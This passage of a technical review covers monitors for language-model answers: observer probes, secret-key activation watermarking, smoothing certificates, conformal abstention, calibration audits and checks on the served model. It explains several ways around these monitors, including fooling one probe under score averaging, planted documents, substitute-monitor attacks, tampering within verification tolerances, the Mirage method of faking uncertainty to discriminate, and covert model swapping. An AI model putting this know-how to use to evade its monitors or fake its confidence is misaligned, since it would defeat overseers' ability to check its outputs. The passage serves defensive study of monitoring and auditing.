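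*Grounding Probes*, from October 2026, describes a design that uses only the second model, called an observer. The observer reads the retrieved documents, the question and the finished answer, but generates no text. A linear probe averages the observer's middle-layer activations over the answer's tokens and predicts whether the answer contains anything the documents don't support. The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 human-labelled responses.

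On 2,700 test responses, probes on four observer models had AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894. Asking the same models directly whether the answer was unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, though with a single untuned prompt. LettuceDetect, a separate detector that marks unsupported passages in the text, had an AUROC of 0.864, and averaging its score with the best probe's raised the AUROC to 0.924. The observer took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer, depending on the model's size.

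The researchers also tried sending only LettuceDetect's uncertain cases to the probe. This improved the ranking less than averaging did and gave worse decisions than LettuceDetect alone, even at the best threshold. But averaging can let an attacker succeed by fooling only the probe. With the researchers' weights, a text-detector score of 0.8 and a probe score of 0.1 combine to 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.415, so the answer would pass at a threshold of 0.5. Flagging an answer when either score exceeds 0.5 would stop it. A red team should test the combination rule as well as the two signals.

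The accuracy figures also need some caution. The test pools six answering models whose rates of unsupported answers range from 9% to 56%, which makes ranking easier. The combined AUROC averages 0.896 when computed separately for each model. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of bad answers caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.76 overall but about 0.40 on the two models with rates near 10%. All six models date from 2023. On another benchmark, AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.70 for summaries and between 0.68 and 0.80 for dialogue. Loading the observer in a different number format from the one used in training lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. The evaluation did not include deliberate attacks.

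#### Which tampering an observer rules out

Min and colleagues recommend outside evidence or a second model because changes to one model's weights can weaken several of its internal signals at once. An observer addresses that particular threat because the answering model can influence it only through text. The table covers the five places where an attacker could interfere.

| Place | What changes with an observer |
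|---|---|
| Prompt | The attacker's text still reaches the observer if it is part of the question |
| Retrieved documents | The observer reads the false document too |
| Model weights | Altered weights can still produce wrong answers but can't disguise the activations that the probe reads, unless the attacker also alters the observer |
| Probe's training data | False labels can still corrupt the probe |
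| Software between model and probe | Changing the answering model's activations no longer hides an error, but changing the observer's activations or the score does |

False documents are the hardest case because the grounding probe checks whether the documents support an answer, not whether the answer is true. If an attacker plants a document with the wrong fee and the model repeats it, the answer is supported and should get a low risk score. The bank would need a different check, such as comparing the answer with its official list of fees. An attacker who knows which open model is the observer can also download it and look for text that fools both probes.

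### A monitor with a secret key

An attacker can prepare less if part of the monitor is random and secret. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) describes such a monitor for harmful responses. It uses a secret key to generate a random direction, whereas an ordinary probe looks for a direction that already exists in the activations. The model is then fine-tuned so that harmful responses move its activations towards the secret direction and harmless ones move them away. A penalty during training keeps the model's output close to the original. The detector averages the cosine similarity between the activations and the secret direction over the response, giving more weight to later tokens.

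The method assumes the attacker knows everything except the key. The attacker can query the model without limit and build copies of the monitor with other keys, but can't query the real monitor or see its decisions. The table gives the share of harmful responses that evaded each monitor at a 1% false positive rate, for one type of automated attack on Qwen2.5-7B. In the last column, the attacker tuned the attack against a substitute monitor.

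| Monitor | Attack ignores the monitor | Attack tuned on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard (reads text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (reads text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

Aremu and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the evasion rate against watermarking is less than half the rate against the next-best monitor. But an attacker can choose not to tune the attack, and the untuned attack worked better against the watermark, evading it 68% of the time. If the attacker uses whichever attack works better against each monitor, the evasion rate is 68% for the watermark and 88% to 93% for the other monitors, so watermarking still helps, but by less. This comparison is rough because the two columns may not use the same set of responses.

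Whether a tuned attack succeeds seems to depend on the key. Prompts that Aremu and colleagues selected for evading one key evaded other keys between 24% and 59% of the time. When they tuned against four keys at once, only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts succeeded, and 6 of those also evaded a fifth key. The fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on mathematics and coding tests by up to about two percentage points.

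Nobody has shown that this works for uncertainty. The training would need to move activations according to whether an answer is wrong, which a model may not represent as clearly as whether a response is harmful. The fine-tuning could also change the answers, so the operator would need a new baseline. If the monitor withholds answers, users can see which ones it flagged, which breaks the assumption that the attacker gets no feedback from the detector.

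### What secrecy costs outside testers

Aremu and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The weights of an ordinary probe make a poor key because an attacker can train a substitute probe. A random key is harder to reconstruct, and an operator can replace it after a leak. With watermarking, replacing the key requires fine-tuning the model again, which took about four hours on one GPU for the 7-billion-parameter model.

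Secrecy makes independent testing harder. A tester without the key can only measure how well the system resists outsiders, which is little evidence of how it would resist an insider or someone with a leaked key. Giving the tester the real key allows a full test but adds another way for the key to leak. A reasonable compromise is to give testers full access to copies of the system with different keys, and text-only access to the real one. They should test several copies, because evasion rates vary widely between keys.

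Aremu and colleagues also warn that hidden monitoring can become opaque surveillance that users cannot contest. An operator can avoid much of this by disclosing that the monitor exists, what it flags, how testers attacked it and how often it fails, while keeping only the key and perhaps the threshold private. The published results should include a test in which the attacker has the secret. If the bank published only the text-only team's 96 hidden errors per thousand questions and left out the full-knowledge team's 240, it would hide how much of its protection depends on the probe and threshold staying secret.

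## Guarantees and outside audits of confidence scores

Even a complete set of published results covers only the attacks that the red team tried. A mathematical guarantee can also cover attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they stay within its assumptions. The best-known guarantees assume either that images are changed only slightly or that questions come from a fixed source, so an operator has to check whether those assumptions hold for a monitor that reads activations.

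### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one whose label provably stays the same under small changes to the input. It has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify each copy.
3. Return the most common label.

A small change to the input can only change the vote a little, because the noisy copies of the changed input largely overlap with those of the original. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the label can't change while the input moves by less than

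R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

The proof shows that, of all the classifiers that could have produced those votes, the one most vulnerable to the attacker's shift has a flat boundary at right angles to that shift. For that classifier, a shift of length r lowers the winning label's share of the vote from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve to the left of x. In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the share from 0.90 to 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 0.50, where the vote is tied.

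Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. If all 300 noisy copies get the same label, the tester can be 95% confident that p_A is at least 0.99. With σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of 1.16. At that noise level, the tester can increase the radius only by using more copies.

More noise gives larger radii but lower accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of the images correctly. For 49% of the images, the label was correct and no change shorter than 0.5 could alter it. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and for 12% of the images the label was correct and no change shorter than 3 could alter it. A change of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift a thousand pixels by 8 steps each on a scale from 0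 to 255.

Smoothing the activation adds nothing for a linear probe. Cohen and colleagues show that a smoothed linear classifier gives the same labels as the original, and that its certified radius equals the input's distance from the decision boundary, which an operator can already calculate from the raw score.

### Bounding the confidence score

A vote ignores how confident the classifier was about each copy, so a copy labelled with 51% confidence counts as much as one labelled with 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the confidence scores instead. For scores between 0 and 1, they prove that

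average after a shift of length r ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(average before) − r/σ)

Under this formula, if a risk score averages 0.9 with σ = 0.5, no shift of up to 0.3 can push the average below 0.75. This would limit how well an attacker could conceal wrong answers. A matching formula limits how far a shift can raise the score, which would limit underconfidence attacks.

The simple bound is often pessimistic because it allows for the possibility that some copies score 1 and the rest score 0. If every copy scores 0.55, it guarantees an average above 0.5 only for shifts of up to about 0.06, although a score that hardly varies around the input should be difficult to move. Kumar and colleagues' second bound uses the full distribution of scores. With unlimited samples, it guarantees an average above 0.5 in this example for a shift of any length. On real images, it gave clearly larger radii than the simple bound.

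*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) lets the classifier abstain and calculates two radii around each input. Within the first, the classifier keeps its label and stays confident, which rules out underconfidence attacks. Within the second, it either keeps its label or abstains, so an attacker can't replace the label with another that looks reliable. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the second radius was up to 20.93% larger than the radius for a classifier that can't abstain.

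The second radius doesn't cover an attacker who conceals an existing error. If a classifier gives a wrong label with low confidence and the attack raises that confidence, the label has not changed, so the guarantee still holds. Kumar and colleagues' bound on the confidence score itself is closer to what a monitor needs.

### Why these guarantees don't carry over to monitors

Bell-curve noise can be added to pixel values but not to words. A developer could instead add it to the vectors that represent the tokens, but the resulting guarantee would cover only small shifts, and an attacker who inserts a sentence or plants a document would go far beyond them. Even a typo can be too large. In the earlier example of a flagged answer with a margin of 1.5, a typo like those that David and colleagues tested would shift the activation at the changed token by more than five times that distance. Most of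 that shift may be at right angles to w and leave the flag in place, but a radius of 1.5 guarantees nothing about larger shifts, whatever their direction.

Smoothing a language model's input would also take a lot of computation, since the model has to run separately on each noisy copy. The model might write a different answer each time, and then the averaged risk score would not describe any particular answer.

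No radius protects against an attacker who controls the software between the model and the probe, because that attacker can make the shift as large as needed or overwrite the score.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that, even for images, these certificates don't show that a model is secure. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but the current label may be wrong, and the attacker may already have altered the input. They give the example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label with a probability of 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, but most of the labels are wrong. The equivalent monitor would give every answer a risk score of 0.25. No attacker could lower its scores, but it would miss every error.

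Cullen and colleagues point out that attackers can also learn from certificates where successful changes can and can't be, so operators should show certificates only to trusted people. They accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other defences. Certificates that cover a limited number of inserted, deleted or replaced symbols would suit text better, and they mention early work of this kind, but a planted document could still involve hundreds of edits.

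### A guaranteed error rate

Conformal abstention guarantees an error rate over many questions instead of the stability of one score. The operator grades the answers to n calibration questions and uses them to choose the threshold. In the version that Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, use, the operator picks the most permissive threshold for which

(hidden errors among the calibration questions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

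where α is the highest acceptable rate. For the bank's limit of 6% and 1,000 calibration questions, the threshold may let through at most 59 hidden errors. The probability that a new question produces a hidden error is then at most 6%, averaged over the possible calibration sets. This holds for any risk score, including a useless one, because a poor score only makes the system withhold more answers.

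Users see only the answers that the system displays, so they care more about the share of those that are right. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, give a lower bound for it:

(share of right answers displayed × model's accuracy) / (share of questions answered + 1/(n + 1))

Suppose the model is right on 70% of 1,000 calibration questions, and the threshold displays 70% of all answers and 90% of the right ones. The bound is about 90%. The formula uses the accuracy on the calibration questions in place of the true accuracy, so it needs a margin for sampling error when the set is small. Xu and colleagues adjusted the model's confidence using measurements of how its layers change the activations. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the displayed answers were right.

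#### What an attacker does to the guarantee

Both guarantees require exchangeability, which means that the new question and the calibration questions could swap places without changing any probabilities. This assumption is reasonable when all the questions are random samples of the same traffic. But an attacker chooses questions or plants documents after the operator has fixed the threshold, so the attacked questions don't resemble the calibration set. Calibrating on attacked questions would extend the guarantee only to similar attacks.

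The guarantee can fail on new data even without an attacker. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested thresholds set on one dataset and used on another, in 16 combinations where the model's error rate was above the target. The displayed answers missed the target in 14 of them. A method that adjusted the threshold during use also failed in 14. A stricter monitor, which received the true result for every question, correctly certified none of the 16.

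*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee that does allow for an attacker. The system draws a threshold at random for each question, receives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down if it displays the answer, and then becomes less likely to draw thresholds that did badly. Feedback on a displayed answer applies to every threshold that would have displayed it, so the system learns faster. The attacker can choose each question after studying all the previous rounds, but can't see the next threshold.

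The number of errors beyond the permitted share then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of questions. With a hundred times as many questions, the limit on excess errors is only ten times as high, so the limit on the excess error rate falls to a tenth. This guarantee covers the long-run average, but it still allows many early errors. It also depends on accurate feedback. If support agents believe a wrong fee and click thumbs-up, the system still controls the rate of thumbs-down but can miss the errors entirely.

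#### How much a system has to withhold

A guarantee can require a system to withhold many answers however good its monitor is. If a share μ of the model's answers is wrong and at most a share α of the displayed answers may be wrong, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all answers. With an error rate of 30% and a target of 10%, this is 0.2/0.9, or 22%. To see why, take 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong. A perfect monitor displays all 700 right ones, and at most 77 wrong ones can join them before more than 10% of the displayed answers are wrong. If the 10% limit applied to all questions instead, the system would have to withhold 200 answers, or 20%.

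Kotte calculated this minimum for several datasets. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, five open models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a 10% error target would require withholding at least 78% of the answers.

The formula also shows how many extra answers an operator withholds because the monitor is imperfect. Capital One's system raised the share of right answers from 90% to 95% by withholding 29.9% of all answers, while the formula gives a minimum of 5.3%. According to Kotte's analysis, when answers are graded only as right or wrong, this gap comes from how poorly the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

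An attacker can raise the minimum by causing more errors, which can create a denial of service without fooling the monitor. If the error rate in the first example rises from 30% to 50%, even a perfect monitor has to withhold 44% of the answers to meet the 10% target.

### When the labels are wrong

A conformal guarantee limits the rate of whatever the grader counts as an error. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters for systems that turn questions into SQL database queries. Their confidence scores came from repeated sampling rather than a probe, but the same problem would affect a guarantee built on a probe's score.

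The usual way to grade a generated query is to run it on one database and compare the result with that of a reference query. This is lenient because two different queries can return the same table by chance. For example, queries for customers over 60 and over 65 return the same result if the database has no customers between those ages. A stricter check runs both queries on dozens of databases and requires the same result on all of them. Liu and colleagues set thresholds for a 10% error rate using labels from the lenient check, then measured the same systems with other labels.

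| Model | Error rate by lenient labels | By stricter labels | By two SQL experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| XiYan-32B | 9.8% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Omni-32B | 9.5% | 19.0% | – |
| Kwai-14B | 10.0% | 18.1% | – |

Every system met its target under the lenient labels, but the experts found nearly twice as many errors on the two models they checked. The experts' figures come from one of three runs, while the others are averages over all three. The stricter labels were too harsh for one model and too lenient for the other. According to the experts, only about 37% of the answers the stricter check rejected were wrong, as were 15% to 18% of those it accepted. The benchmark was part of the problem, since Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of its questions had a faulty reference query.

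The choice of labels also affected the confidence scores' measured performance. In all 16 comparisons, scores based on agreement between samples did better when the labels came from the same databases used to determine which samples agreed. With XiYan-32B, switching the score to the stricter databases raised its AUROC by 8.3 points under the stricter labels, but by only about 1.5 points under the expert labels. A developer who uses the same language model to label a probe's training data and to grade its test answers could get a similarly inflated result, which they could detect with a sample of expert labels.

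### Auditing a provider that fakes uncertainty

In the cases so far, the operator has wanted honest scores, but a provider can also gain from false ones. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away a certain group of applicants. Openly rejecting them could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its model unsure about them and, citing caution, sends them through a long review that most will abandon.

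They built this attack and called it Mirage. It trains the model normally outside the chosen group. Inside the group, it trains the model towards a nearly even spread of probabilities with a slight lead for the right label:

- probability of the right label: ε + (1 − ε)/C
- probability of each other label: (1 − ε)/C

where C is the number of labels and ε sets the size of the lead. For a loan model with two labels and ε = 0.2, the targets are 0.6 and 0.4. The model still predicts correctly, so an audit of its accuracy finds nothing, but an abstention threshold of 0.7 would stop nearly everyone in the group.

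An auditor can detect the Mirage attack by checking calibration. The auditor sorts reference cases into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The model should be right about 60% of the time when its confidence is about 0.6, but Mirage creates cases at that level where the model is right much more often.

A provider could report false confidence values and may refuse to show the auditor its model. Rabanser and colleagues solve both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing it. The provider first commits to a model, so it cannot swap models later in the audit. It then proves that this model produced each confidence value, that each case went into the right bin, and that the gap in every bin is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

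The table shows the results for four of their five datasets. Calibration error is the expected calibration error over all bins.

| Prediction | Group with lowered confidence | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after | Gap in the affected bin | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan (2% of cases) | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.42 s |
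| Income over $50,000 | Married professionals (8%) | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 s |
| Age from a photo | White men (23%) | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 | 333 s |
| Type of object in a photo | Willow trees (1%) | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 | under 333 s |

Accuracy hardly changed, while the calibration error at least doubled each time. The increase for willow trees is too large to come from 1% of the cases alone, so the retraining must also have disturbed the model's confidence on other cases. A more careful provider might avoid that side effect. The overall error would then rise very little, and the auditor would have to rely on checking each bin.

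#### What the reference data must contain

The audit works only if the reference data includes enough people from the affected group, but the auditor doesn't know which group that is. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the group from the reference data, the gap shrank and the attack became much harder to detect. A random sample needs about 1,400 applicants for a 95% chance of including at least 20 from a group that makes up 2% of all applicants. An auditor who suspects discrimination against particular groups can instead sample each of them separately.

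The cases also need correct labels, and the provider should not have seen them, since it could prepare the model to do well on them. Collecting fresh data costs the auditor more. Rabanser and colleagues also let the provider supply the data, but then someone has to trust the provider to choose a representative sample.

A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, because models can become miscalibrated by accident. A provider can also lower confidence only slightly, which is harder to detect but makes the group harder to separate from ordinary applicants.

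The same check could in principle detect faked confidence, since wrong answers with low risk scores also create a gap between confidence and accuracy. But if the false confidence appears only when a prompt contains the attacker's text, the reference data would have to contain such text. Nobody has run this audit on an activation-based uncertainty monitor.

Proving time is the main obstacle for language models. The proofs for 1,400 loan applicants would take about ten minutes, and those for 1,400 face photos would take more than five days. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that one proof system needed 803 seconds for a single pass through Llama 2 13B. At that speed, proofs for 1,400 finished answers would take about 13 days, which may be acceptable for a yearly audit but not for live traffic.

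### Checking that the served model is the audited one

An audit is of little use if the provider runs a different model the next day. A file fingerprint identifies the weights the provider has stored, but users need to know which weights it runs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the published weights. Such a substitution can make an uncertainty monitor unreliable even when the answers look fine, because w may not fit the substitute's activations.

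A provider can make substitution hard to detect by sending only a small share of requests to a cheaper model, a practice *API-TAIL* (2026) studies. It might also recognise the auditor's questions and use the right model for those. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software check reliably catches a determined provider and that trusted hardware is the strongest option. Such hardware runs code in a sealed area of the processor and signs a statement of what it ran.

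#### Why the checks need a tolerance

Rounding differences can make an honest server fail a check that requires its results to exactly match those from a trusted copy of the model. In tests for *EigenAI* (2026), outputs always matched on graphics processors of the same type but never between Nvidia's A100 and H100. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a major update to Nvidia's software changed the activations of a Qwen model by 1% to 5% of their length. Most checks therefore accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets a limit for each arithmetic operation, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that recomputes parts of the work in trusted hardware and accepts results that are close enough.

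In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider sends a short fingerprint of its activations. The provider and verifier use a shared random seed to compress each activation vector into a few numbers in the same way. The compression roughly preserves distances, so the verifier can run the text through its own copy of the model and compare fingerprints instead of full activations. To decide how large a distance between fingerprints to accept, the verifier measures the differences between honest servers with various processors and settings. With fingerprints for only two tokens, the method almost perfectly detected a model whose weights had been reduced from 16 bits to 4. Detecting smaller changes took up to 20 tokens.

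Choosing which servers count as honest requires some judgement. For one Qwen3 model, a popular software library produced differences as large as those from a deliberate reduction in precision. If the verifier treats that library as normal, it also has to accept the reduction. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the library from their main results and left users to decide whether to accept it.

A fingerprint also can't prove that the model wrote the text. A dishonest provider could write any answer, run it through the right model, and send a valid fingerprint. This matters less for a monitor that scores the finished answer, because the activations, and therefore the risk score, would still be correct for that text.

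#### What a cheat can do within the tolerance

If a verifier accepts any activation within 5% of its own, an activation of length 10 can shift by 0.5. Someone on the server could align that shift against w and lower the score by 0.5, which is enough to hide every wrong answer that scored less than 0.5 above the threshold. The verifier can prevent most of this manipulation by also comparing risk scores. A rounding difference of the same length would change the score by only about 0.008 if its direction were random, so a drop of 0.5 would stand out. A tester should first measure the real differences, because rounding errors may not be random with respect to w.

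Cankaya removes the tolerance altogether. Rounding follows fixed rules, except in a few operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order, so a verifier can reproduce it to the last bit. The provider has to record the type of processor, the exact weights, how it splits the model across processors, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Cankaya's program, running on ordinary computer chips, used such information to reproduce the activations that a small Qwen3 model produced on four types of Nvidia processor. The provider can store a hash of one late activation for each answer instead of the activations themselves.

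The verifier needs to recompute only a random sample. If the provider has falsified 0.1% of its records, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one falsified record. This sample would probably expose a provider that regularly swaps models, but it could easily miss a targeted attack. If someone on the server altered the activations for just five of 100,000 answers, the sample would miss all five 85% of the time.
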